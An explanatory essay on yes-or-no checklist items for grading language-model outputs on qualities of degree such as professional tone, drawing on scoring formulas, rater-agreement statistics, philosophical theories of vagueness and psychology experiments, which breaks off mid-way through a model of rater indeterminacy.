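# Yes-or-no checklist items for qualities that come in degrees

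## What is a yes-or-no checklist item, and why use one for a matter of degree?

In a checklist evaluation, a grader answers a series of yes-or-no questions about a piece of text, and the share of "yes" answers becomes its score. Researchers and companies use such checklists to assess large language models, the AI systems that write answers, summaries and emails on request. Much of this writing has no single correct version that a program could compare it to, so a person or a second language model has to judge its quality. The judge often gives a rating, say from 1 to 5, for something broad such as helpfulness. A checklist replaces that rating with narrower questions.

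Some of the questions are about plain facts, such as whether an email names a date. Many others are about graded qualities, which a text can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as clarity, politeness or a professional tone. An email can be fairly professional, or professional apart from one joke, and the yes-or-no format has no answer for either. It is an open question whether leaving out intermediate answers makes the judgement clearer or only makes it look clearer.

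### From a broad criterion to a score

Evaluators often use "rubric", a term borrowed from education, for any explicit set of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, and an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and tone. An atomic rubric consists of minimal yes-or-no propositions, so the evaluator decides "whether" rather than "how much". Each proposition is an item, and the evaluator answers it separately for each output.

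First, experts write the items or a language model derives them from the task. The annotators in *RubricBench* (2026) wrote two to ten items per task, each with exactly one constraint. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) instructs language models to write items that each test exactly one thing and have "an unambiguous yes/no answer".

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, give an example that shows how hard it is to follow the instruction to be precise and avoid vague wording. The task was to make an email asking an employer for a day off more professional. The language model GPT-4o, given that instruction, generated items for judging the rewritten email. One was "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?" GPT-4o could hardly have left tone out, since the task was about tone. Another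 item concerned whether the email clearly stated the request, including the specific date.

Three invented emails on the same subject will serve as the standing example:

- The formal email: "Dear Ms Okafor, I would like to request a day's leave on 14 March. I have completed my work for that day and can answer questions by phone. Kind regards, Daniel Reed."
- The chatty email: "Hi Ngozi! Any chance I could have 14 March off? All my stuff is done, promise :) Thanks a million, Dan."
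- The rude email: "not coming in one day this week. you'll cope."

Once the items are written, a language model called the judge model checks another model's output against them. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for this kind of evaluation, sends the judge model a separate request for each item, to reduce the risk that its assessment of one quality affects its verdict on another. The judge model returns "met" or "unmet" with a short explanation. It can also return "cannot assess", which is meant for outputs that do not contain enough information to decide.

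The last step is arithmetic. Each item j has a weight w for its importance and an answer a, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the score of an output with k items as a weighted sum, divided by the total weight:

score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The division keeps scores comparable between tasks that have different numbers of items or different weights. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses the same formula with weights that annotators assign, and then averages over tasks. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) the weights already add up to 1, so the division drops out. Without weights, the score is simply the fraction of "yes" answers, which *AutoChecklist* (2026) calls the pass rate. Applied to the three emails, with invented weights, the formula gives:

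| Email | Is the tone professional? (weight 3) | Does the email name a date? (weight 2) | Does it end with the sender's name? (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | yes | yes | yes | 6/6 = 1 |
| Chatty | yes or no? | yes | yes | 6/6 = 1 or 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Rude | no | no | no | 0/6 = 0 |

Some checklists also contain items for faults, which have negative weights. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract these penalties from the sum, divide by the total of the positive weights alone, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If an item for dismissiveness had weight −2, the rude email would get −2/6 before the limit was applied, and its recorded score would still be 0.

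Half of the chatty email's score depends on the answer about tone. Gunjal and colleagues note that the formula would work equally well with continuous values in place of 0 and 1. An answer of 0.5 on tone would give the email 4.5/6, or 0.75. Restricting the judge to two answers is therefore a choice that needs its own justification.

The restriction causes almost no difficulty for the item on the date. "14 March" is a date, and the rude email has none. Someone might hesitate over "next Friday", but adding half a line to the item would settle that. The chatty email, however, is a borderline case for the item on tone, an output to which the item's wording neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and it is not obvious what similar addition would settle it.

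Researchers who want to describe tone, rather than pass or fail it, treat it as a scale. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a language model labels the formality of emails from 1 (highly informal or blunt) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (polished and corporate). A yes-or-no item on the same quality needs a threshold on such a scale, which is the degree at which a given rater changes from "no" to "yes". Rao and Callison-Burch describe binary items as "thresholded decisions", though an item like "Is the tone professional?" leaves each rater to decide where the threshold is.

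### The case for pass or fail

Practitioners who prefer binary answers know that quality comes in degrees, but they object to how people use rating scales. Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evaluating AI products, makes this argument in hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025). Engineers like the 1–5 scale because it seems to carry more information and to show gradual improvement. But the difference between neighbouring points, such as 3 and 4, is subjective, and annotators apply it inconsistently. Two annotators who have the same opinion of the chatty email may give it different scores.

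Annotators also choose the middle of the scale when a decision is hard. A 3 can then mean "this tone is middling" or "I could not make up my mind", and readers of the data can't tell which. Husain argues that a pass-or-fail choice forces people to decide. He also says that binary decisions take less time, and that ratings require larger samples to detect a statistical difference between two systems.

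Husain suggests tracking gradual progress, which the scale was supposed to show, by counting smaller yes-or-no checks. Instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, a team can list five expected facts and record that an output contains four of them. This keeps each check simple while the count still shows how accurate the output is. CheckEval (Lee et al., 2024) similarly scores a broad criterion such as fluency by the share of "yes" answers to detailed questions about it.

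Splitting a quality into sub-checks works best when the quality really is a collection of separable parts, as a list of expected facts is. For tone, an example of an acceptable rubric in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) shows what the parts might be. The rubric is for a professional email declining a meeting, and it awards points for a refusal with an alternative time, a greeting and sign-off, and the absence of negative or insulting language. None of these criteria uses the word "professional", and a grader can easily check each one. But the chatty email also has a greeting and a sign-off and insults nobody, so it would score as well as the formal one on the criteria that concern manner. The sub-checks may therefore measure something slightly different from the quality the evaluator started with.

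In an earlier version of Husain's advice, as summarised by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), one domain expert should give all the verdicts, since one person is more consistent than several. The expert should also write a critique explaining each verdict, which preserves the nuance that the verdict drops. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a longer guide, treats trouble deciding whether an example should pass as a sign that the definition of success needs refining. A borderline case is therefore a reason to rewrite the item. The guide also recommends an all-must-pass rate over complicated weighted scores, though it describes its advice as sharp opinions about what works in most cases, not universal truths.

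Under this method, judgements are consistent largely because one person applies one threshold. That is a sensible way to run a product team, but the item itself may still be vague. Chen and colleagues claim much more for the format, writing that turning judgements of degree into yes-or-no checks works by "eliminating interpretive ambiguity at its root".

### What a forced answer may hide

The opposing suspicion is that the ambiguity remains and just isn't recorded. A yes-or-no item is a forced choice, so the rater must pick exactly one option even if more than one seems reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates this recorded choice from the response set, which holds all the options that the rater considers reasonable. A rater's response set for the formal email is just "yes", but for the chatty email it may well include both "yes" and "no".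 Two raters with that same response set can record opposite answers, and one rater can answer differently on different days without a change of mind. The "cannot assess" verdict doesn't solve this, because the chatty email isn't missing any information relevant to its tone.

A "no" can also hide partial success, where an output meets only some of an item's requirements or meets them only to some degree. Evaluators often set a rule for such cases. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instructs its judge to output 1 when the criterion is fully met and 0 otherwise. *RuACT* (2026) rules out partial credit and counts an item as absent if any required part is missing, though where an item merely lists examples, one of them can be enough. For an item with countable parts, such as "gives a date and a reason", this kind of rule is clear, but an email with only the date gets the same 0 as an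 email with neither. The rule is less clear for tone, because nobody has defined a fully professional email. A strict judge model might fail the chatty email over its smiley, giving it the same 0 on tone as the rude one.

Suppose two managers read the chatty email and both place it at 4 on the seven-point formality scale. One expects at least a 4 from staff and answers "yes", while the other expects a 5 and answers "no". This is threshold disagreement, in which raters see the same degree of the quality but put the cut-off in different places. Matching answers can also mislead, because a generous reader with a high threshold and a harsh reader with a low one may both answer "yes".

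The managers might also disagree about what counts towards professionalism. Published definitions differ. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a paper on job applications, defines "professional tone" as respectful, business-like, well-organised and credible, with no exaggerated guarantees. The formality scale in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* runs only from blunt to polished, and warmth falls under a separate empathy scale. An application in immaculate corporate prose that promises to triple the employer's profits would rank higher for polish than a plain, friendly one that makes no unrealistic promises. The friendly one may well rank higher on the broader definition. Moving the threshold could not reconcile raters who rank the two applications in opposite orders.

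### Measuring whether raters agree

Much of the evidence on these questions consists of agreement figures. The simplest is raw agreement, the fraction of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge the tone of ten emails. Both answer "yes" for seven and "no" for one, and they disagree on the other two, with each rater answering "yes" for one of them. Raw agreement is 8/10, or 0.8.

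That figure can be high simply because both raters usually answer "yes" and so often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. In the example, each rater answers "yes" for eight emails in ten. If their answers were independent, both would answer "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "no" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

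Macro F1 handles lopsided answers differently. It builds on the F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of one rater's "yes" answers that the other shares) with recall (the fraction of the other's "yes" answers that the first shares). F1 for "yes" is twice the number of shared "yes" answers, divided by that number plus the number of splits, which here gives 14/16, or 0.875. For "no" it is 2/4, or 0.5. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.69. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses it because it counts both answers equally, however rare one is. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, notes that the result is the same whichever rater serves as the reference.

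All three measures depend on which outputs happen to be in the sample. For example, a strict and a lenient manager judge four formal emails, four rude ones and two chatty ones, and they disagree only on the chatty ones. Raw agreement is again 0.8, but kappa is now about 0.62 and macro F1 is 0.8. If the two chatty emails are replaced with one more formal email and one more rude one, all three figures rise to 1, although neither manager has changed their threshold.

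## Why do some yes-or-no questions have borderline cases?

Some doubtful cases can be settled by finding a missing fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, but can work out his body mass index. An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle, because "there is incompleteness in the question itself". Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, and "professional" seems to have absolute ones. No missing fact explains the managers' split over the chatty email, since a grader who has read it, knows the office and has consulted a dictionary has nothing left to look up.

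### Changing one word at a time

There seems to be no exact point at which an email stops being professional, and the sorites argument shows why. *The Psychology of Vagueness* (Alxatib and Pelletier, 2011) traces the argument to Eubulides of Miletus, who formulated it about heaps of grain in the 4th century BCE. If taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then by repetition a single grain would be a heap too.

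Suppose Daniel Reed edits the formal email into the rude one through a long series of drafts, changing one word each time. "Dear" becomes "Hi", "completed" becomes "finished", and so on, until all that remains is "not coming in one day this week. you'll cope." The argument then runs:

1. The first draft has a professional tone.
2. If a draft has a professional tone, so does the next draft, which differs from it by one word.
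3. Therefore the last draft has a professional tone.

The first statement is true, and applying the second statement over and over leads from it to an absurd conclusion, so the second statement must be false. But then somewhere in the series a professional draft comes just before an unprofessional one, and a single word makes the difference. It is hard to believe that replacing "completed" with "finished" could do that.

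A single word sometimes matters, as an insult would. But the argument only requires a series of small edits, and a patient editor can probably supply one. Philosophers call this insensitivity to small changes "tolerance", and van Rooij writes in *Vagueness and linguistics* that their discussion of vagueness concentrates on it.

A grader who reads the drafts in order still has to switch from "yes" to "no" somewhere. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, describe how people do this with ages. They classify 65 years as old when they compare it with 65 years and a day, but as middle-aged when they compare it with a day less. The switch therefore depends partly on the comparison and is poor evidence of a boundary in the word's meaning. The same difficulty arises with checklists, even when nobody has constructed a series. Several thousand model outputs may well include emails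 about as similar as neighbouring drafts, and a grader using a yes-or-no item has to give different answers for some of these similar emails.

An evaluator can declare a boundary, for instance that a professional email contains no smileys and no first names. The *Vagueness* entry contrasts vagueness, which such a declaration can't remove, with ambiguity, which it can. "Child" is ambiguous between "offspring" and "immature offspring", and a speaker can clear that up by declaring which sense they meant. But no speaker can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners would take that as a special use for a special purpose. The rule about smileys likewise introduces a new concept under an old name. The evaluator can defend it as simple and useful, but not as what "professional" meant all along. So even if yes-or-no checks remove ambiguity, as Chen and colleagues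 claim, they don't necessarily remove vagueness.

### Which items leave the threshold open

Some graded qualities have a fixed cut-off. In *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007), the linguist Christopher Kennedy divides gradable adjectives, those that allow comparisons such as "taller" or "wetter", into relative and absolute ones. A relative adjective such as "tall" applies to things that exceed a standard that varies with context. An absolute adjective relates a thing to one end of a scale. For example, a rod is straight only if it has no bend, and bent if it has any. Kennedy argues that absolute adjectives aren't vague, even though they are gradable.

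A comparison answers the yes-or-no question for some qualities but not for others. If one towel is wetter than another, it is wet, but a man can be taller than his brother without being tall. The same is true of checklist items. An email with more jargon than another contains jargon, and if one answer is more complete than another, the other is incomplete. But if one email is more professional than another, both, one or neither may be professional.

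| Item | Standard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | relative: professional enough for the context | how much is enough |
| Does the reply fully answer the question? | maximum: nothing is missing | what the question called for, and how small a gap a grader overlooks |
| Does the reply contain any jargon? | minimum: more than none | which words are jargon |

Specifying the context helps with a relative item, since a law firm and a surf shop expect different emails, but borderline cases remain. The *Vagueness* entry gives the example of "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", and "professional for an email to one's own manager" would also have borderline cases.

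The cut-off for "fully answers the question" is fixed at the top of the scale, but graders can still disagree about what a complete answer contains. Suppose the manager had asked which day Daniel wanted off and whether his work was covered. The chatty email gives the day and adds that "all my stuff is done". One grader might accept this, while another expects to hear who will deal with urgent queries. People also use words like "fully" loosely, as when they call a theatre full with three seats empty. If someone points to the seats, the speaker will usually concede that the theatre isn't literally full, whereas a manager who called the chatty email professional need not take that back when someone points to the smiley.

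The item on jargon has its cut-off at zero, so one jargon word produces the same "yes" as thirty. Borderline cases still arise because it can be unclear whether a word is jargon. For example, "leave" in the sense of a day off may or may not count, and if it is the only candidate in the text, the whole answer depends on it.

Some items mix these standards. GPT-4o's item asked whether the email maintained a professional tone "throughout". That word sets a maximum for how much of the email must qualify, since all of it must, but leaves open how professional each sentence has to be. An instruction to answer "yes" only when a criterion is fully met has a similar weakness. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, distinguish closed scales from open ones, and an open scale has no end point for "fully" to refer to. When people say "completely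 professional", they often mean "without a lapse", and what counts as a lapse depends on the standard the instruction was supposed to supply.

### What a forced answer records, on three theories

The main theories of vagueness differ on what is wrong with the sorites argument, and therefore on what a "yes" means for the chatty email.

Epistemicists such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson (1994) accept the sharp boundary. They hold that one draft in Daniel's series is the last professional one, and that vagueness is our ignorance of which draft it is. Most of them think we can never find out, because that draft and the next one give a reader practically the same evidence. If the two managers disagree about the chatty email, one of them is wrong, and no expert can say which. The yes-or-no format suits this view because it holds that every email is either professional or not, although a "yes"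 close to the boundary is a guess.

The usual objection to a sharp boundary is that people's loose and varied use of a word seems unable to fix one so exactly, and nobody notices one by introspection. Bonini and colleagues (1999) answer that people plausibly follow other principles of meaning that they don't reliably acknowledge. They gave questionnaires to 652 students in Italy. Some students named the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and others the greatest height at which it is false. In one trial the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, leaving a gap of about 11 cm where neither answer applies. Bonini and colleagues infer that people assume a sharp boundary, are unsure where it lies, and would rather withhold a word than misapply it. Alxatib and Pelletier, who re-examine this work, think the same gap supports theories on which some statements are neither true nor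 false. Either way, graders who answer "yes" only when they are sure will disagree about the emails in such a gap with graders who answer "no" only when they are sure.

Supervaluationists, such as the philosopher Kit Fine (1975), consider all the acceptable boundaries at once. On the seven-point formality scale, the formal email is at 6, the chatty one at 4 and the rude one at 1. If 3, 4 and 5 are all acceptable cut-offs for "professional", the formal email passes at every cut-off, so "this email is professional" is true of it. The claim is false of the rude email, which passes at none. The chatty email passes at 3 and 4 but fails at 5, so the claim is neither true nor false of it. If a grader is forced to choose, a "yes" for the chatty email mostly shows which cut-off the grader happened to use.

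This also answers the sorites. Each cut-off has a last professional draft, so the second statement is false on all of them. But which draft is last depends on the cut-off, so it isn't true of any particular draft that it is the last. Critics find it strange that it can be true that there is a last professional draft, but not true of any particular draft that it is the one. They also ask which cut-offs are acceptable. If 5 is and 7 isn't, what about 6? Supervaluationists can reply that "acceptable" is vague too, but then they need acceptable ways of making that word precise, and the same question arises again without end.

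In degree theories, truth ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose that Daniel needs fifty edits to make a professional draft unprofessional, and that each lowers the truth of "this draft is professional" by 0.02. In a common version of the theory, the statement "if the draft was professional before this edit, it still is" is then 0.98 true for each edit. This explains why the statement is so tempting, but the fifty small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. If a chatty email is professional to degree 0.5, neither yes nor no is accurate, and a yes-or-no item rounds 0.5 to 1 or 0. Degrees of truth are different from degrees of the quality. Two emails can differ in polish and both be professional to degree 1, so the theory doesn't imply that every difference in polish should affect the score.

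It is hard to say what would make 0.5 correct and 0.48 wrong. Critics also object to what the theory implies about contradictions. Under the usual rules, which Ripley (2011) sets out in *Contradictions at the borders*, "not A" has the value 1 minus that of A, and "A and B" has the lower of the two values. "The tone is professional and it isn't professional" is therefore half true for the chatty email. Many philosophers think it is plainly false, and Fine takes only one sentence to reject the idea that a borderline contradiction could be true.

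Adding a third answer, such as "borderline", would still leave unclear cases, since some emails lie between professional and borderline. In the words of the *Vagueness* entry, "Any finite number of intermediates just delays the inevitable." A third answer may also change how people understand the other two. Alxatib and Pelletier worry that people would read "true" as "completely true" and choose the middle answer even for quite tall men.

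Husain's argument for making people decide doesn't easily apply to absolute borderline cases. According to the *Vagueness* entry, hesitating is not a fault when there is nothing to decide. A product team may still have to decide whether to send the email, but the record of that decision shouldn't be read as a finding about the email's tone.

### How people treat borderline cases

Much of the early experimental work concerned nouns. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, showed 30 students 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, and asked whether the first belonged to the second. The students answered the same questions again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with each other, and often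 changed their own answers, about things of intermediate typicality, such as bookends.

*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that 17% of answers differed from the majority's and 12% changed between sessions. In a replication by Hampton and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 19% and 10%. These averages include many easy pairs. For borderline pairs, the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives a reversal rate of up to 22%.

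The figures provide a rough check on the advice to let one expert give all the verdicts. If a share p of people give the minority answer on a pair, two people picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least p because a minority is at most half. Two different students would therefore have disagreed on at least 17% of the pairs, compared with 12% for one student asked twice. A single judge is more consistent than two, but still changes a fair number of answers.

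Reversals leave it unclear what people think at the moment of answering. To find out, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5′4″ to 6′6″, and gave them four statements about each man to mark as "true", "false" or "can't tell". The man in the middle was 5′11″:

| Statement about the 5′11″ man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
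| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The other rows give reason to doubt that the students formed two opposing groups of nearly equal size, as the first row suggests. Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 19 also called one of the simple statements true and the other false. A definite answer about "tall" therefore didn't show that the student thought the matter was clear. Response sets raise the same worry about ratings. The answers also depended on whether the statement was positive or negative. While 44.7% called "tall" false, only 25% called "not tall" true, so a negative checklist item may not simply reverse the answers to the positive one.

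Few students chose "can't tell", and Alxatib and Pelletier count this against the view that vagueness is ignorance. A referee objected that people dislike an option that sounds like giving up, so the students may have marked "false" to be safe. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that the students should then have marked "tall and not tall" false as well, but nearly half called it true. Their own explanation, which uses the supervaluationists' cut-offs, is that people read "tall" on its own strictly, as tall by every acceptable cut-off. On that reading "tall and not tall" would apply to nobody, so people read the phrase more loosely, as tall by some cut-offs and not by others. If graders do the same, a grader could answer "no" to "Is the tone professional?" and still agree that it is professional in a way.

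Ripley measured how strongly people agree with sentences that seem to contradict themselves. He showed 149 students seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from far apart in the first pair to touching in the last. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Two of the sentences were "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" and "The circle both is and isn't near the square". The second sentence uses "near the square" only once, which makes it harder to argue that people change the meaning of the phrase partway through.

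Average agreement was highest for the third pair, at 4.1, but students peaked at different pairs, and the most common individual maximum was 7, full agreement. So although the average is close to the middle of the scale, it is misleading to read it as the half-truth that degree theories predict. Just over half of the students (76) gave ratings that rose to a peak somewhere in the series and then fell, while only 14 answered 1 throughout, as someone who rejects every contradiction would. Ripley thinks the two best explanations are that people aren't really agreeing with a contradiction, or that they are and the contradiction is true. Neither experiment settles which theory of vagueness is correct, and both used simple visual judgements. They do show that many people will endorse "both" or "neither" when given the option, which yes-or-no items don't include.

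### Different cut-offs or different criteria

Height and distance each vary along a single dimension, but professionalism varies along several. Alxatib and Pelletier set aside words like "religion", where several dimensions compete. People can disagree about what counts towards such a word, as well as about where the threshold lies. Hampton found signs of this when he reanalysed the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. The chance of a "yes" largely followed a threshold curve as typicality rose, but some things deviated from it systematically.

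Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, developed a way to separate disagreement about cut-offs from disagreement about criteria using only yes-or-no answers. Suppose some people judge whether an activity is a sport by physical effort, and they rank chess, darts, hiking and swimming from least to most effort. A strict person accepts only swimming, a more lenient one adds hiking, and a very lenient one adds darts. Each list contains the one before it because these people differ only in their cut-offs. Someone who cares about rules and competition might accept chess and darts but reject hiking, and no cut-off on effort produces that list.

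Verheyen and Storms had 250 psychology students in Leuven judge 24 candidates for each of eight categories, including sports, fish, tools and vegetables. They then fitted a statistical model that sorts people into groups without knowing their criteria. Members of the same group rank the candidates in the same order and can disagree only about where the cut-off falls, while different groups disagree about the criteria themselves. For four of the eight categories, the students split into two groups, as Verheyen and colleagues later reported, and the groups emphasised different attributes. Different cut-offs therefore did not explain all the disagreement. The students were similar in age and education, and a more varied set of graders could well differ more.

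The method needs many answers from each person, because a single disagreement over the chatty email looks the same whether one manager has a higher threshold or only one of them thinks smileys matter.

Verheyen and colleagues then asked whether one person's criteria can change. Sixty students judged 132 candidates twice, a month apart. Three of the six categories were ordinary ones, such as fish, and three were made up for a purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house. The students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the others. Only eight candidates, including goldfish and hammer, got the same answer from everyone both times. The model put 73% of the students in a different group the second time for at least one category, which suggests that they had changed what they were looking for. Psychologists had usually attributed such reversals to a shifting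 threshold. The 73% figure may be too high, because the researchers had chosen categories already known to split people into two groups, and a student near the dividing line could change groups by altering a few answers.

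## What are raters disagreeing about when they split on one item?

Two managers who give opposite answers about the chatty email may have different thresholds or look for different things, or one of them may have misread it. A simple model of how a rater arrives at "yes" shows which of these explanations we can distinguish using the recorded answers. The model assumes at first that everyone means the same thing by "professional".

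### Different thresholds and inconsistent readings

Suppose every email has a degree of professionalism x between 0 and 1, and each rater has a threshold t on the same scale. The impression an email makes varies from one reading to the next, because raters get tired or have just read something much worse. The rater therefore perceives x + e, where the error e is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and follows this rule:

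answer "yes" if x + e > t

Suppose also that thresholds follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) across raters, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_t. The errors follow another normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_e. A rater answers "yes" when t − e is less than x. If thresholds and errors are independent, their variances add, so t − e is normal with mean μ and variance σ_t² + σ_e². This gives:

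share answering "yes" = Φ((x − μ) / √(σ_t² + σ_e²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows, so the share of "yes" answers rises along an S-shaped curve as emails become more professional.

For example, let the average threshold μ be 0.5 and the total spread, the square root in the formula, be 0.15. An email at 0.6 is then 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, standard deviations above the average threshold, and Φ(0.67) is about 0.75. If a share p of raters answer "yes", two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which here is about 0.62. With invented degrees for the three emails, and for a version of the chatty one without its smiley, the results are:

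| Email | Degree x | Share answering "yes" | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.9 | 99.6% | 99% |
| Chatty, without the smiley | 0.6 | 75% | 62% |
| Chatty | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Rude | 0.1 | 0.4% | 99% |

The formula uses only the total spread, so these figures can't show how much of it comes from thresholds and how much from errors. A σ_t of 0.12 with a σ_e of 0.09 gives a total of 0.15, and so does the reverse. Adding raters wouldn't distinguish the two cases if each rater answered only once, because both would produce the same table.

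Asking the same people again does separate the two, because a rater's threshold carries over to the second reading and the error doesn't. Let ρ be the part of the total variance that comes from thresholds, σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²). For an email exactly at the average threshold, the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π:

| σ_t | σ_e | Same rater, asked twice, agrees | Two different raters agree |
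|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 0.09 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 0.12 | 62% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.15 | 50% | 50% |

The remedy depends on which row applies. If most of the spread is error, one person can rate the item several times, and the majority answer will be stable. If most of it comes from different thresholds, that person will give the same answer each time, and someone has to decide whose threshold to use. Letting one expert give all the verdicts, as some advise, means choosing that expert's threshold.

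Raters need time to forget their first reading before they do the second, which is why McCloskey and Glucksberg waited about a month. But Verheyen and colleagues found signs that people's criteria also change over a month, so some apparent errors may be raters changing their minds about what matters.

Language models used as judges are also inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that their reliability is low when they score the same material in separate runs, and that in the worst case their ratings are "almost arbitrary". This variation between runs corresponds to σ_e. Averaging over runs reduces it but gives no information about σ_t, since all the runs come from one judge. A judge model that gave the same answer on every run could still have its threshold at 0.7, which would make it stricter than about nine raters in ten if the whole spread of 0.15 came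 from thresholds.

### How clear cases raise the agreement figure

Most test sets contain many outputs that nobody would argue about. Suppose 80 of 100 emails are clear, half like the formal email and half like the rude one, and the other 20 are at 0.5, like the chatty one. The expected agreement between two raters is then 0.8 × 0.992 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%.

The raters' 89% agreement comes mostly from the clear emails. On the 20 borderline emails, they agree no more often than two coin flips would match, and those emails account for about 94% of all the splits. The 89% is therefore not good evidence that "Is the tone professional?" is a well-defined question.

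Kappa doesn't solve this. It is about 0.79 in the test set just described. If all 80 clear emails resembled the formal one, raw agreement would still be 89%, but kappa would drop to about 0.43 because chance agreement would be much higher. The raters and the borderline emails are the same in both sets. Reporting agreement separately for clear and borderline emails would be more informative, but the evaluator needs a way to identify the borderline ones without relying on the splits, such as a separate graded rating.

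### Raters who weigh different features

The model puts every email on one scale, and that fails when raters disagree about what counts. Consider a fourth email, the cold one: "Kindly note that the undersigned will be absent on 14 March. Direct all queries elsewhere." It is more polished than the chatty email but less courteous. Suppose two managers agree on how polished and how courteous each email is, and both have a threshold of 0.5. The first manager's idea of professionalism is 80% polish and 20% courtesy, and the second manager's is the reverse:

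| Email | Polish | Courtesy | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70, "yes" | 0.40, "no" |
| Chatty | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.46, "no" | 0.64, "yes" |

The two managers disagree about both emails, although they have the same threshold and neither misread anything. No single value of x for each email could produce both managers' answers without error, because the first manager's answers require the cold email to be more professional than the other one, and the second manager's require the opposite.

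An analyst who had only one answer from each manager on each email would probably not notice. Each email has one "yes" and one "no", so both would score about 0.5 on the one-scale model and look borderline. The analyst might then ask for a stricter standard to get the managers to agree. With both thresholds at 0.75, the managers would agree to reject both emails, but they would still rank them in opposite orders.

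Repeated readings reveal the mistake. Each manager gives the same answers the second time, so error is not the main cause of the disagreement. Different thresholds on a single scale can't explain it either, because the managers' answers cross over. Verheyen and Storms' method also uses crossed answers to sort people into groups.

### Raters who accept both answers

A rater may also conclude, from a single careful reading of the chatty email, that "yes" and "no" are both defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model such raters in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, a preprint of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call the condition rating indeterminacy and treat the recorded answer as the last step of a process that starts with the rater's response set, the answers the rater finds defensible.

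Raters can accept both answers for different reasons. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* mentions two: the instructions may give too little context, or a concept may be poorly defined. The response set is the same in both cases, but adding context helps only raters who lacked it.

For a given email and a yes-or-no item, the model has three ingredients:

- θ lists the shares of raters who, after careful thought, would accept "yes" only, "no" only, or both.
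- The error matrix E describes inattention. Its entries are the probabilities that a rater whose considered response set is one of the three reports each of the three.
- The forced-choice matrix F contains the probabilities that a rater with a given reported set picks "yes" or "no" when only one answer is allowed.

Multiplying them gives O, the shares of "yes" and "no" that end up in the data:

O = F(Eθ)

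Take 100 raters, of whom 30 accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no" and 40 accept both. Assume for now that nobody makes an error, so E changes nothing. The first two groups have no choice to make. If f is the probability that a rater who accepts both picks "yes", the recorded shares are:

share "yes" = 0.3 + 0.4 × f

share "no" = 0.3 + 0.4 × (1 − f)

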